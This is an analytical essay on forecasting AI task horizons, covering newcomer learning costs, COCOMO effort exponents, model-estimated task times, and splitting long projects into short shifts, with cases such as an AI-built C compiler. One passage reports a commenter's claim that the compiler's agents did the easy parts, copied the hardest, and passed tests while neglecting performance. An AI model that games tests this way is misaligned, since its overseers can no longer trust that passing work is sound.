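The first term is the work the newcomer would do without getting faster, and the second is the extra work they get done because they learn. The table uses an assumed starting speed of one-tenth of full speed, in line with METR's issues, and three months for "a few months" (own arithmetic).

| Insider's time | Multiplier if full speed takes 3 months | Multiplier if full speed takes 12 months |
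|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 8 hours | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 1 month | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.45 |

The calculation does not use Greenblatt's estimates, but its result for a one-month job is close to his range of 2 to 4. It also supports Newman's suspicion about short tasks. The ratio stays near ten over the first few hours because the newcomer has barely started to speed up. Most of the decline comes between a day and a month of work, so a forecaster who looked only at tasks of up to an hour could easily mistake the ratio for a constant.

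On very long jobs, the total time a newcomer loses becomes fixed, because the loss stops once they reach full speed. In this calculation, the total is about 1.4 months in the smaller projects and 5.4 months in the large one. It is therefore reasonable to treat the loss as fixed for a job lasting several years, as long as it is measured in months and not in minutes.

The calculation could be wrong in either direction. A rising number of tasks per month reflects learning about many parts of a project, as well as about colleagues and procedures. Someone hired for a single job can concentrate on the code it requires and might reach full speed much sooner. The *GazePrinter* survey's estimates of hours or days also suggest that newcomers can do useful work before they know the code well.

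On the other hand, counting tasks probably makes newcomers look better than they are, because developers do more demanding work as they gain experience. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, productivity kept rising throughout the three years they measured. The importance of developers' tasks also grew at a roughly steady rate over that period, whether judged by the effect on customers, the whole system, the team or future work. A newcomer who had to do a central task immediately could therefore be at a disadvantage for much longer than a few months. Some of the continuing improvement may come from general experience, which Greenblatt excludes from his estimate.

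In METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues also treat one month as roughly the point where this disadvantage begins to shrink. They write that junior software engineers often need weeks of onboarding before they contribute economic value, and they cite an *HR Magazine* article for a range of a few weeks to more than a year. They chose one month as a forecasting target partly because new hires begin to complete onboarding around then, so an AI system with a one-month horizon might be able to acquire context as an employee does.

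This fits a learning time that grows with the job better than a fixed 80 minutes, but onboarding only loosely measures the time spent learning a codebase. It also includes learning how the company works, and employees often start doing useful work midway through it. Someone with six months of onboarding may therefore have lost much less than six months of work.

### How much of the work is reading

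Two studies that recorded computer use found that developers keep reading throughout a project. A fixed time penalty would be plausible if they instead did most of their reading when they joined and then mainly wrote code.

In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues followed 78 professional developers on seven projects at two outsourcing companies in China for two weeks. Their software recorded 3,148 working hours of activity in programming tools, web browsers and document editors. On average, developers spent 58% of this time understanding code and documents, 24% navigating through them and only 5% editing code. The share spent on understanding ranged from 52% to 64% across the projects.

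Most of a developer's time therefore goes to activities that unfamiliar code can lengthen. Suppose it lengthens only understanding and navigation, which together took 82% of the time. For a whole job to take a newcomer twice as long as an insider, these activities would have to take 2.2 times as long, and for it to take ten times as long, they would have to take 12 times as long (own arithmetic). A twelvefold increase is easy to imagine for a five-minute fix whose location the insider already knows. It is much harder to imagine for a month of work, because the insider also spends more than 90 hours reading and the newcomer can reuse what they learned in the first week.

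Reading takes up a large share of developers' time even when they work on their own code. For *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, Minelli, Mocci and Lanza recorded 18 developers working on personal projects of their choice in Pharo, a Smalltalk programming environment. Eleven of them had more than five years' experience with Pharo. Xia and colleagues report that developers in that study spent 70% of their time on understanding.

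The sample is small despite its 738 recorded sessions. They cover 197 hours (Xia and colleagues say more than 700). By my calculation, three developers account for 86% of the 197 hours. One developer supplied more than half the sessions. Minelli and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and note that Pharo is not a standard industrial tool.

Both studies define "understanding" broadly. Minelli and colleagues infer it from the pauses between actions, treating a pause of more than about a second in typing or mouse movement as the start of reflection or planning. Changing this threshold between 0.15 and 1.5 seconds did not affect the findings, but no threshold can separate working out what old code does from deciding what new code should do. Xia and colleagues adapted the same approach, and their figure includes time spent reading tutorials about general tools. So only part of the 58% or 70%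 concerns knowledge of a particular codebase.

With that reservation, both studies are evidence against a small fixed cost for newcomers, because people keep having to understand code long after they join a project. Neither study directly measures the newcomer's extra time, so they don't show whether the penalty is a constant multiplier or a growing cost. They do suggest why the ratio of newcomer to insider time should fall on longer jobs, where insiders also reach code they have forgotten or never knew and so have less of an advantage.

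The kind of work also matters. Developers spent a significantly larger share of their time understanding code in projects that had already been released than in projects still under development. The project averages are 61% and 55% (own arithmetic). METR's issues were small repairs and additions to existing code. A month-long job is more likely to include a lot of new code, which the newcomer knows as well as anyone because they wrote it. This would reduce the multiplier on long jobs even if the newcomer never caught up on the older code.

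Poor documentation can increase the penalty. Two developers interviewed by Xia and colleagues had led the re-engineering of old systems with few or no documents, and they said developers on those projects had to spend more than 90% of their time on understanding. If all other work took as long as usual, raising that share from 58% to 90% would make the whole job about 4.2 times as long (own arithmetic). This is a rough estimate based on interviews, but it concerns entire projects and shows that a multiplier at the top of Greenblatt's usual range is possible on long jobs. Another interviewee pointed out that teams using agile methods, which put working software before extensive documentation, leave new members with little to read.

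The recordings contain little direct evidence about newcomers. Five of the ten interviewees said that understanding a program takes long partly because developers don't know its business logic, the rules it implements for its users. One called this very common among people who had just joined. But when Xia and colleagues examined 200 stretches of more than 20 minutes spent on understanding, they attributed none to this cause. The most common cause they found was missing or insufficient comments, which affected 46% of the stretches. Insiders can sometimes fill in a missing comment from memory, so some of these delays may still have been longer for people with less context.

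The researchers also excluded, as an outlier, the participant whose data could have shown the most about joining a project. He had just joined his team and worked long days to learn the code, recording 96 hours in two weeks against a median of 37.4. Even if he spent only the hours above the median learning the project, that is 59 hours, or 44 times the fixed time overhead suggested by METR's issues (own arithmetic).

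## How effort grows with the amount of software

The recorded hours also depend on how much software a job involves, even when everyone working on it knows the code. Software engineering researchers have long disagreed about whether twice as much software takes twice the work.

### Counting software

Software size is usually measured in lines of code. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), which documents a model for estimating software costs, counts logical statements, so the layout of the code doesn't affect the count. It excludes purchased software, standard libraries and, usually, test programs that the team does not deliver.

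Function points instead measure what the software does. An analyst counts its inputs, outputs, inquiries, internal data groups, and files shared with other systems, and gives each a weight from 3 to 15 according to its type and complexity. A small program with one input, one output and one internal data group, all of average complexity, has 4 + 5 + 10 = 19 function points. At the manual's conversion rates, the same program would take about 1,000 lines of Java or 2,400 lines of C (own arithmetic).

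### The COCOMO exponents

The standard formula for effort is

effort = A × size^E

Effort is in person-months, A is a constant, and E is the scale exponent. If E is 1, doubling the software doubles the effort. If E is above 1, effort grows faster than size, a diseconomy of scale. If E is below 1, larger projects need less effort per line, an economy of scale.

Barry Boehm's original COCOMO (Constructive Cost Model), published in 1981, estimates effort from code size raised to an exponent. The exponent is 1.05 for small teams doing familiar work, 1.12 for intermediate projects, and 1.20 for projects with tight technical constraints. Ten times as much code takes 12.6 times the effort at an exponent of 1.10 and 15.8 times at 1.20 (own arithmetic).

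COCOMO II, which its developers calibrated on 161 projects, calculates the exponent from five ratings:

E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of the five ratings)

The five ratings cover how much the work differs from earlier projects, how rigid its requirements are, how much architectural risk is unresolved, how badly the people involved work together, and how immature the organisation's development process is. The exponent is 0.91 with the best possible ratings and 1.226 with the worst. For 100,000 lines of code, the manual's estimates are 194 person-months with the best ratings and 832 with the worst. A project rated "nominal" on all five has an exponent of 1.10 (own arithmetic).

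Poor cooperation can add at most 0.055 to the exponent E, about a sixth of its full range (own arithmetic). Most of the variation in E in this model comes from the other four ratings, which would matter to some extent even if one person did all the work.

### Why larger projects may cost more per line

The USC Center for Software Engineering attributes diseconomies of scale mainly to communication between people and to integration, which means getting the parts of a system to work together.

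Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the communication argument famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In practice, effort grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, presumably because most pairs on a large project rarely need to talk.

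The same formula applies to the parts of a program. Ten modules have up to 45 interfaces between them. In the manual's example, changing two of the ten means checking 17 interfaces, because each changed module has to work with the eight unchanged ones and with the other changed one. A lone programmer has no colleagues to consult but still has to check all 17. Good design reduces the number by limiting which modules depend on each other.

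Testing and administration may also take a growing share of the work. *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models* (Jørgensen and Kitchenham, 2012) cites the software writer Steve McConnell, who argues that people write code at a nearly constant rate on projects of any size, but that other activities take a larger share of the effort on larger projects. Together, these claims imply an exponent above 1.

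Brooks also estimated how much more effort a finished systems product takes than a program that runs for its author. Making the program general, tested and documented enough for others to use and maintain triples the effort. Making it work as a component of a larger system triples the effort again, so the finished product takes about nine times as much effort as the bare program. This rule of thumb comes from experience, and the effect is separate from the scale exponent because the two versions could perform the same function. It matters for forecasts because an automatically scored benchmark task may be closer to the bare program than to the product.

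### Evidence that larger projects can be cheaper per line

In many datasets, effort grows more slowly than software size, which means the exponent is below 1. Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite a survey of twelve studies whose exponents ranged from 0.66 to 1.49, with eight of the twelve below 1. Walston and Felix's early analysis of IBM projects gave 0.91, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *COCOMO* page.

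Economies of scale are plausible for small projects, because setting up tools and standards takes about the same effort however much code the team writes. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, tried to reconcile the view that software has economies of scale with the view that it has diseconomies. In their model, effort per line falls as projects grow to a "most productive scale size" and rises beyond it. Their nine datasets showed both patterns, but the most productive size varied widely. Banker, Chang and Kemerer (1994), in *Evidence on economies of scale in software development*, also found both economies and diseconomies in 11 datasets. If these findings are right, no single exponent can describe how effort grows across projects of every size.

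*Explaining the Cost of European Space and Military Projects* (Briand, El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) found that effort across 64 projects grew with code size raised to the power 0.73. With that exponent, ten times as much code takes only 5.4 times the effort (own arithmetic). The paper also reviews earlier work by Kitchenham, who found that most exponents across 12 datasets did not differ significantly from 1, the value at which effort grows in proportion to size.

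Code size alone explained about 42% of the variation in effort on the space and military projects. Adding the team's peak size raised this to about 72%, and for the same amount of code, a team twice as large took roughly twice the effort. Briand and colleagues attribute this partly to communication. But managers assign more people to jobs they expect to be difficult, and effort is by definition the number of people multiplied by the time they work, so team size and effort would be strongly associated even if communication took no time. Briand and colleagues found no significant evidence that larger teams changed the scale exponent.

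### Why the studies disagree

In *The question of scale economies in software* (2002), Kitchenham asked why researchers disagreed about how effort grows with software size. Jørgensen and Kitchenham later showed that much of the disagreement could come from how researchers fit the line relating effort to size.

Ordinary regression assumes that the variable used to make the prediction contains no error. When researchers predict effort from size, random mistakes in measuring size flatten the line and lower the exponent. When they predict size from effort and then turn the formula round, mistakes in measuring effort raise it. The two exponents are related by

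exponent from predicting effort = r² × exponent from predicting size

Here r is the correlation between the logarithms of size and effort. If r is 0.8 and the two logarithms have the same spread, the first method gives an exponent of 0.8 and the second gives 1.25, so the same data can appear to show either a strong economy of scale or a strong diseconomy. Most studies use the first method, which may explain why so many report economies.

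By this relation, the space and military projects' exponent of 0.73 and r² of 0.42 imply that the reverse regression would have given about 1.74, meaning that effort grows faster than size instead of more slowly. A compromise that treats the scatter in both variables equally gives 1.13 (own arithmetic). Which exponent is closest to the truth depends on where the scatter comes from. Inconsistent line counts bias the usual method because they introduce error into size, but differences in people's skill do not, since they change effort without affecting how size is measured.

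Shape of Code's *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016) recommends regression methods that allow for error in both variables. These methods need an estimate of the size of each error, which the data usually don't contain. The post's example uses 10%, described there as a guess.

Counting errors lower the exponent further when projects are similar in size, because the errors then make up more of the apparent variation in size. Among the datasets that Jørgensen and Kitchenham examined, those with less variation in size tended to have lower exponents, although the relationship fell just short of statistical significance.

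The choice of projects can have a similar effect. The European Space Agency's database, which supplied the 64 projects, had entry criteria such as more than 12 months of effort. A small program could meet that criterion only if it took unusually more effort than others of its size. Leaving out the quick small projects therefore overstates the effort small software takes and lowers the exponent. Companies may also cancel large projects that go badly before anyone records their total effort, which would make large software seem to take less work than it does.

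Reused code can also make large projects seem unusually productive, if they reuse more of it than small ones and researchers count every line. COCOMO II therefore converts modified code into an equivalent number of new lines, based on how much of it changes, how hard it is to understand and how well the programmers know it. Complete unfamiliarity can at most double that number (own arithmetic). This is far less than the slowdown of METR's contractors but similar to Greenblatt's estimate for a month-long job. For maintenance, the model applies the exponent only to the code that people add or change, because an earlier version that used the size of the whole product overestimated the work.

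Because of these biases, the many exponents below 1 are weak evidence that large projects take less effort per line. But the biases do not show that the exponent is above 1. A value between 1 and 1.2 seems reasonable for large team projects, but it could be lower for jobs of a few days or weeks because getting started takes a fixed amount of effort.

### What the exponent does to a time axis

Under the effort formula, doubling a time horizon in hours multiplies the amount of software by 2^(1/E), which is a doubling only when E is 1. The table gives this multiple for several values of E (own arithmetic).

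| Exponent | Source | Effort for ten times the code | Software from twice the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | Briand and colleagues | 5.4 times | 2.58 times |
| 0.91 | COCOMO II, best ratings | 8.1 times | 2.14 times |
| 1.10 | COCOMO II, nominal ratings | 12.6 times | 1.88 times |
| 1.20 | COCOMO 81, tightly constrained projects | 15.8 times | 1.78 times |

The difference accumulates over many doublings. A working month is 167 times as long as an hour, but it yields only 105 times as much software if the exponent is 1.10, and 71 times as much if it is 1.20 (own arithmetic).

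The doubling time measured in amount of software equals the doubling time measured in human hours multiplied by the exponent E. If horizons double every four months in human hours, the amount of software doubles every 4.4 months when E is 1.10 and every 4.8 months when E is 1.20 (own arithmetic). This correction is small compared with the gap between published doubling times of 89 and 207 days.

A forecaster shouldn't apply even that correction automatically, because the COCOMO formula describes team projects. The manual's example of an average large project has 100,000 lines and takes 587 person-months, with about 20 people working for 30 months. Some of that time goes to meetings and waiting for decisions, which one person working alone would largely avoid. The project's solo time (the working time one person would need to do all of it) could therefore be well below 587 months. However,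 that person would lack the other 19 people's specialised knowledge.

At an exponent of 1.10, the formula gives 466 person-months for 100,000 lines. At the formula's rate for a 1,000-line project, the same code would take 294 person-months (own arithmetic). The extra 172 include both coordination, which a lone worker avoids, and integration, which a lone worker still has to do, and the formula doesn't separate the two. The exponent is probably closer to 1 for a lone worker than for a team, but no study described here measures the solo exponent.

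Benchmark tasks are also much smaller than the projects that cost models usually describe. At nominal ratings, COCOMO II predicts only about 400 lines of finished code from a 167-hour month (own arithmetic). The exponent therefore matters more for forecasts about whole software products than for the horizons METR has measured so far.

### Estimating hours for work too large to time

Paying people to complete long projects just to record their times is expensive, so researchers often use expert guesses instead, as METR did for some of its longer tasks.

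Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* provides some evidence on how accurate such guesses are. It uses a dataset of open-source software tasks for which developers estimated the time in advance and then tracked it. On 1,000 of these tasks, the correlation between the logarithms of estimated and actual times was 0.67. The estimates therefore accounted for about 45% of the variation in the logarithm of actual time (own arithmetic), even though the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took.

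Estimates by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, had a correlation of 0.46 on the same tasks. The model received only each task's title and description, so the comparison favours the developers. Showing it ten tasks with their real times raised the correlation only to 0.48. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

#### METR's method

METR gave a language model much more information in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). The study used 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions but kept the changes to the code. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed to produce the successful result without AI. METR told it to exclude failed and abandoned work and time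 spent setting up the agent.

Dividing these estimates by the time staff actually spent gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these savings as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. In one person's sample, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

METR checked the judge's time estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated eight from the finished code changes and issues. The judge was typically within a factor of two to three of the human estimate and usually gave the longer time. The correlation between the logarithms of the estimates was 0.83. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody had measured how long any of the 34 jobs took without AI, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes that people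 and the judge share.

#### Epoch AI's Codex study

Epoch AI adapted the method to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It analysed 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. For each pull request, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated how many hours one engineer working alone without AI would need to reproduce the change, and Epoch AI used the median of the three estimates. It divided those hours evenly among the days on which people had worked on the pull request, then added up each contributor's hours for each day.

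The share of contributor-days with at least 24 estimated hours was 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025, 0.7% in the third and 1.0% in the fourth. It then rose to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.2% in the second. The 2.0% figure comes from only about two of 101 days, so the rise since late 2025 is better evidence of a change than the year-on-year comparison. The share of days with at least 12 hours also rose, from 7.3% in late 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026.

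The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request the highest estimate of hours was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates were twice the true figure, the 24-hour threshold would correspond to 12 hours of work, which a person could do unaided on a long day. The upward trend would remain, but it would no longer follow that no one could have done the work in a day.

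Epoch AI did not check its estimates against measured times. It acknowledges that METR's validation does not directly apply to them, because Epoch AI's models were given code changes instead of full transcripts. The estimated hours are also an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

These hours differ from those on METR's chart because Epoch AI told the models to assume an engineer who already knows the codebase and to leave out meetings and waiting for reviews. METR's baseliners were new to each task. Adding up the estimates for separate pull requests also assumes that effort grows in proportion to the amount of work, with no extra time for a larger project beyond what the models include in each change.

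Model estimates could still help extend a time axis to longer tasks, but the errors that Anthropic found would distort the trend. If the estimates grew only with the square root of the true time, a fourfold increase in an AI system's true horizon would look like a doubling, and the doubling time would look twice as long as it really was (own arithmetic). Judges that read the finished code may avoid much of this problem, but confirming that would require tracked times for large projects completed without AI.

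## When a long project is many short tasks

Even a perfectly measured working time can make a large project look harder than it is. A project that would take one person a thousand hours might consist of a hundred ten-hour jobs, and an AI system might be able to do each of those jobs even if it could never manage the project as a whole.

### Solo time, team time and shift length

METR's chart uses solo time, one person's working time for the whole project. Team time is the calendar time a large team would need. Shift length is the shortest stint per worker that would still let a series of replaceable workers finish the project. Each worker leaves for good after one shift, and the next has only the code and any notes to go on.

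For a one-hour bug, all of these are about an hour. A second programmer can't speed up the search much, because each step depends on the result of the last. Someone who takes over after half an hour has to repeat most of the first person's reasoning, so a series of people working much shorter shifts might never fix the bug.

Solo time and shift length can differ widely for a product that would take one person a year. In an invented example, the solo time is 2,000 hours. Six people working together finish in three months, spending some of their time on coordination. Workers who each stay for only two weeks can also complete the product, so the shift length is 80 hours, or 4% of the solo time. An AI system with an 80-hour horizon might then build the product as a series of shifts, even though METR's measure would put the job far beyond that horizon.

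### Why longer work may be easier to split

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in her 2026 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and is nearly impossible to share, because the right next step depends on everything already tried. A simple browser game takes a day and has separable parts, but the parts affect each other. Whoever writes the game logic needs to know how the graphics work, for example, so one person is probably still fastest.

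Two people can split a month-long job, with one building the checkout pages of an online shop while the other builds the inventory screen, and a written design helps even someone working alone. Teams nearly always divide projects that take several person-years. Cotra suspects that most of these projects are collections of jobs lasting a few weeks. She compares them to a school test with 100 questions that take 30 seconds each. The test takes 50 minutes (own arithmetic), but a pupil only needs to be able to answer 30-second questions. A mathematician's year-long work on a hard conjecture may be a rare exception.

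In an extreme version of this argument, AI systems that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Some would divide up the project, others would carry out the pieces, and with good records, none of them would need to understand the whole.

Cotra thinks splitting a long project into short tasks probably won't fully work. People on a well-organised project still benefit from a sense of the larger goal that their task lists don't capture. It might take two months just to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense to finish it.

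Two months of planning is about 334 working hours, or about four times the 80-hour horizon in the extreme version. If dividing a project always took a third of the project's length, a five-year project would need 20 months of planning, and no fixed horizon would be enough for every project. The planning might itself be divisible. At the same ratio, dividing the two-month planning job would take 111 hours, and dividing that 111-hour job would take 37 hours, which a system with an 80-hour horizon could manage (own arithmetic). But planning may be the hardest part to divide, because its purpose is to make the pieces fit together.

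### Team time as a measure of difficulty

A colleague whom Cotra calls Tom, presumably Tom Cunningham, proposed that team time might be a better proxy for a task's intrinsic difficulty than solo time. The choice has mattered little so far because METR's tasks range from one second to perhaps 20 hours, and team time and solo time are very similar over that range, but they could soon diverge rapidly.

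If AI progress is steady when measured in team time, horizons measured in solo time would grow faster than exponentially. The invented example below assumes that the team-time horizon doubles every four months and that longer tasks can occupy more people at once. It ignores coordination time, so solo time is team time multiplied by the number of people.

| Months from start | Horizon in team time | People who can share the work | Horizon in solo time |
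|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 1 | 20 hours |
| 4 | 40 hours | 1.5 | 60 hours |
| 8 | 80 hours | 3 | 240 hours |
| 12 | 160 hours | 8 | 1,280 hours |

The solo-time horizon triples in the first four months, quadruples in the next four and grows more than fivefold in the last four. This acceleration lasts only while longer tasks can be shared among more people. If the number of people stayed at eight, the solo-time horizon would go back to doubling every four months. If no task needed more than 160 hours of team time, an AI system with a 160-hour team-time horizon could do a project of any size, and the solo-time curve would become vertical.

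Real projects may fall well short of this. COCOMO II's 20-person example still has a team time of two and a half years.

Team time is also harder to measure than solo time because it depends on the team's size and organisation, and METR already struggles to pay individuals to complete long tasks. Team time also includes meetings and waiting for colleagues, which may delay AI systems much less. Cunningham's proposal is therefore more useful as a warning about extrapolating solo times than as a replacement for them.

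### The 20-fold gap on easily checked work

In the 2026 Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of about 4 and considers one well above 100 plausible. He thinks horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Together, these estimates imply that the same system's horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on ordinary company work (own arithmetic).

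Greenblatt put the horizon on easily checked tasks at between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. This range is his judgment from demonstrations and his own trials, and no suite of tasks with measured human times supports it. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 240 hours, or 1.4 working months, near the bottom of the range. A three-year horizon would be about 500 times as long as Opus 4.6's (own arithmetic).

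Greenblatt attributes the gap mainly to an AI system's ability to correct itself. The system can write tests and then improve its program against them for as long as the budget lasts, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project. Easy checking also helps companies train their models on such work. But he thinks performance is much worse on tasks that a company can check during training but the AI system can't easily check on its own, which suggests that checking during the work matters more than checking during training.

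This gives him a separate reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. A system that reliably detects and fixes its mistakes has no obvious maximum task length, so beyond some point each doubling of its horizon should be easier than the last.

Greenblatt tried his own system for coordinating AI agents on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, which could be about 1% to a third of a project (own arithmetic). One result came close to or surpassed a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low, although he says he has since found ways to improve it. He spent one to two hours writing the initial guidance, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going. He did not identify the projects, so other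 researchers can't check the estimates.

### How long each worker would need to stay

One commenter on Greenblatt's post proposed defining the horizon instead by shift length, the shortest time each person could work on a project that would still let an unlimited supply of people finish it. The commenter thought the shift length for Greenblatt's easily checked projects might be a few days or a week, rather than months or a year.

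The argument is strongest for rebuilding an existing program when tests are available. A newcomer can pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, change the new code, and rerun all the tests to check that nothing else broke. Someone with a few days could make progress this way without understanding the whole program. The search for security flaws divides similarly, because different people can look in different places and others can follow up the most promising leads.

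The commenter would expect a huge team of such workers to make many mistakes that the tests did not cover and to write code that was hard to maintain. AI systems seemed to fail in roughly the same ways. If the comparison is right, they succeed on very large projects mainly because the work divides easily, and they should do less well on equally long work that is hard to hand to newcomers.

Greenblatt broadly agreed and thought a shift length of a few days was reasonably likely, but he objected to the unlimited supply of people. He had assumed in his estimates that an AI system would spend between 1% and 100% of what human labour would cost, so a fair comparison also has to limit the human labour. He suggested a cap of about 100 times the hours the task would normally require. A one-week horizon would then mean that the AI system had a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each worked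 for a week before being replaced.

Greenblatt also warned that a short shift length can represent a large effect. He thought an AI system with a one-week shift length could speed up AI research a lot, while a one-week horizon in solo time would matter much less. A one-week shift is only one stint on a project that may last for years. Forecasters therefore can't apply a threshold set in solo time, such as one working month, to shift lengths. Greenblatt thought shift length might be more consistent across kinds of work but harder to translate into real-world impact. As an alternative, he suggested reporting solo-time horizons separately for different groups of tasks.

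His other reservation was that AI systems may become especially good at handovers, both at leaving notes for other instances and at picking up the state of a project from what is written down. Human shifts would then be a poor guide to how far AI systems can divide their work.

The commenter accepted the need for a labour limit, but thought that dividing these particular projects might add little labour, even with fairly short shifts. The remaining disagreement is about how much extra labour it takes to divide other kinds of work. Greenblatt's trials offer some evidence. On an AI research task where the program was already well optimised, his agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, compared with months on the two software projects. The main obstacle was finding and choosing good ideas. This supports the commenter's view, but the comparison covers only three tasks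 and was made by one person.

### What new workers cost

The time a newcomer needs to learn a project limits how short the shifts can be. Suppose the project requires S hours of productive work, and each worker stays for T hours and spends the first h of them learning the project. Each worker then contributes T − h productive hours, so the project needs S/(T − h) workers. Multiplying by the T hours each one works gives

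total labour = S × T/(T − h)

The table uses a project of 1,000 productive hours and a learning time of 8 hours (own arithmetic).

| Shift | Productive hours per worker | Workers | Total labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 152 | about 7 | 1,053 hours |
| 40 hours | 32 | about 31 | 1,250 hours |
| 20 hours | 12 | about 83 | 1,667 hours |
| 10 hours | 2 | 500 | 5,000 hours |
| 9 hours | 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 hours |
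| 8 hours or less | 0 | – | the project never finishes |

Week-long shifts add only a quarter to the labour, but the total rises steeply as shifts shorten towards the learning time, h. If labour is limited to m times the normal amount, S, the shortest possible shift is h × m/(m − 1). This gives 16 hours for a limit of twice the normal labour and 8.1 hours for Greenblatt's limit of 100 times (own arithmetic). In this formula, shifts must be longer than h however many workers are available.

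The ratio T/(T − h) is the context multiplier from the fixed-cost formula, applied to each worker's share of the project. It therefore also ignores that smaller pieces usually require less learning. If someone could divide all 1,000 hours into 12,000 fixes like METR's five-minute ones, newcomers who spent 81 minutes on each, the contractors' average, would need 16,200 hours in total, in shifts of about an hour and a half (own arithmetic). This is well within Greenblatt's limit. How far a project can be divided therefore depends on whether somebody can define pieces that require little knowledge of the rest.

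The formula leaves out the work of defining those pieces and fitting the results together, which Cotra guesses could add a third to a six-month project. The formula also assumes that every step fits into one shift. If a design problem takes one person 60 hours of thought, workers who each have 40 hours won't solve it unless they can write down partial insights for their successors.

It also assumes that handovers take no time and lose no information. If every worker on a 10-hour shift spent one hour writing notes, only one productive hour would remain, and the total would double to 10,000 hours. But if those notes cut the next person's learning time from 8 hours to 4, each worker would have five productive hours and the total would fall to 2,000 (own arithmetic). Small differences in note quality can therefore determine whether short shifts are practical.

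Mistakes have a similar effect. If each 10-hour worker left errors that took others two productive hours to repair, the project would make no progress. Good tests limit the damage by exposing an error before the worker who made it leaves, which may be why short shifts work so well on projects that are easy to check. Poorly structured code makes short shifts less productive because everyone who comes later needs more time to learn it.

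### The C compiler

The best-known AI-built project of this kind is a compiler for the C programming language. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write it from scratch in Rust. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, using $20,000 of computing, and the compiler can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) reports that the agents worked in parallel on a shared repository and coordinated their own changes.

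The project averaged about 50 lines of finished code and $10 per session (own arithmetic). A new session normally starts without memory of earlier ones. The project is therefore evidence that a long series of short sessions can produce a large working program, but much weaker evidence that an AI system can keep track of a whole project of that size.

Carlini had also done some of the work that makes short stints possible. He had to design the tests, the working environment and the feedback that let the agents continue without him (sahilds1, 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). C compilers are also unusually well suited to this approach, because the language has a detailed standard and a huge amount of existing C code can serve as a test.

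It's unclear how long people would need for the same job. Cotra says projects like this would take people many weeks or months on their own. The COCOMO II estimate for this much code is far higher, at 466 person-months, but it assumes a finished product, which the compiler is not. A person might also have written a shorter compiler.

Opinions of the compiler's quality differ. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI systems take over implementation. Carlini could not fix some limitations, including the lack of a compiler for the 16-bit x86 code that Linux uses in the first stage of booting a PC.

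A commenter under Greenblatt's post was much harsher, citing a comparison with GCC, a standard open-source compiler. The commenter claimed that Claude had implemented only the easy parts, copied the hardest of those, and produced something over 100,000 times slower than a real compiler. A slowdown that large may apply only to particular programs. But if it occurs at all, it fits the pattern of workers who satisfy the tests and neglect the rest, since a very slow program will still pass a test that checks only for correct output.

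### Rebuilding whole programs

METR and Epoch AI studied such projects more systematically with a benchmark called MirrorCode. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full version in June. An AI system has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read its documentation and check its version against visible tests. A solution counts only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, including hidden ones, which make up 34% of the total on average.

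The main example in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that rebuilding it would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251, which is between 0.4% and 3% of the engineer's cost at an assumed $100 an hour (own arithmetic). The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so the task is still unsolved under the benchmark's rule, although Epoch AI reasonably considers the result near-perfect.

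The human time is the weakest part of this comparison because it is an estimate whose upper end is more than eight times its lower end. COCOMO II's nominal formula gives about 62 person-months for 16,000 new lines, which is 16 times Epoch AI's upper figure (own arithmetic). Part of the difference is real, because someone copying a finished program doesn't have to decide what it should do. But a forecaster who estimated solo time from the size of the software would get a far longer horizon from the same result.

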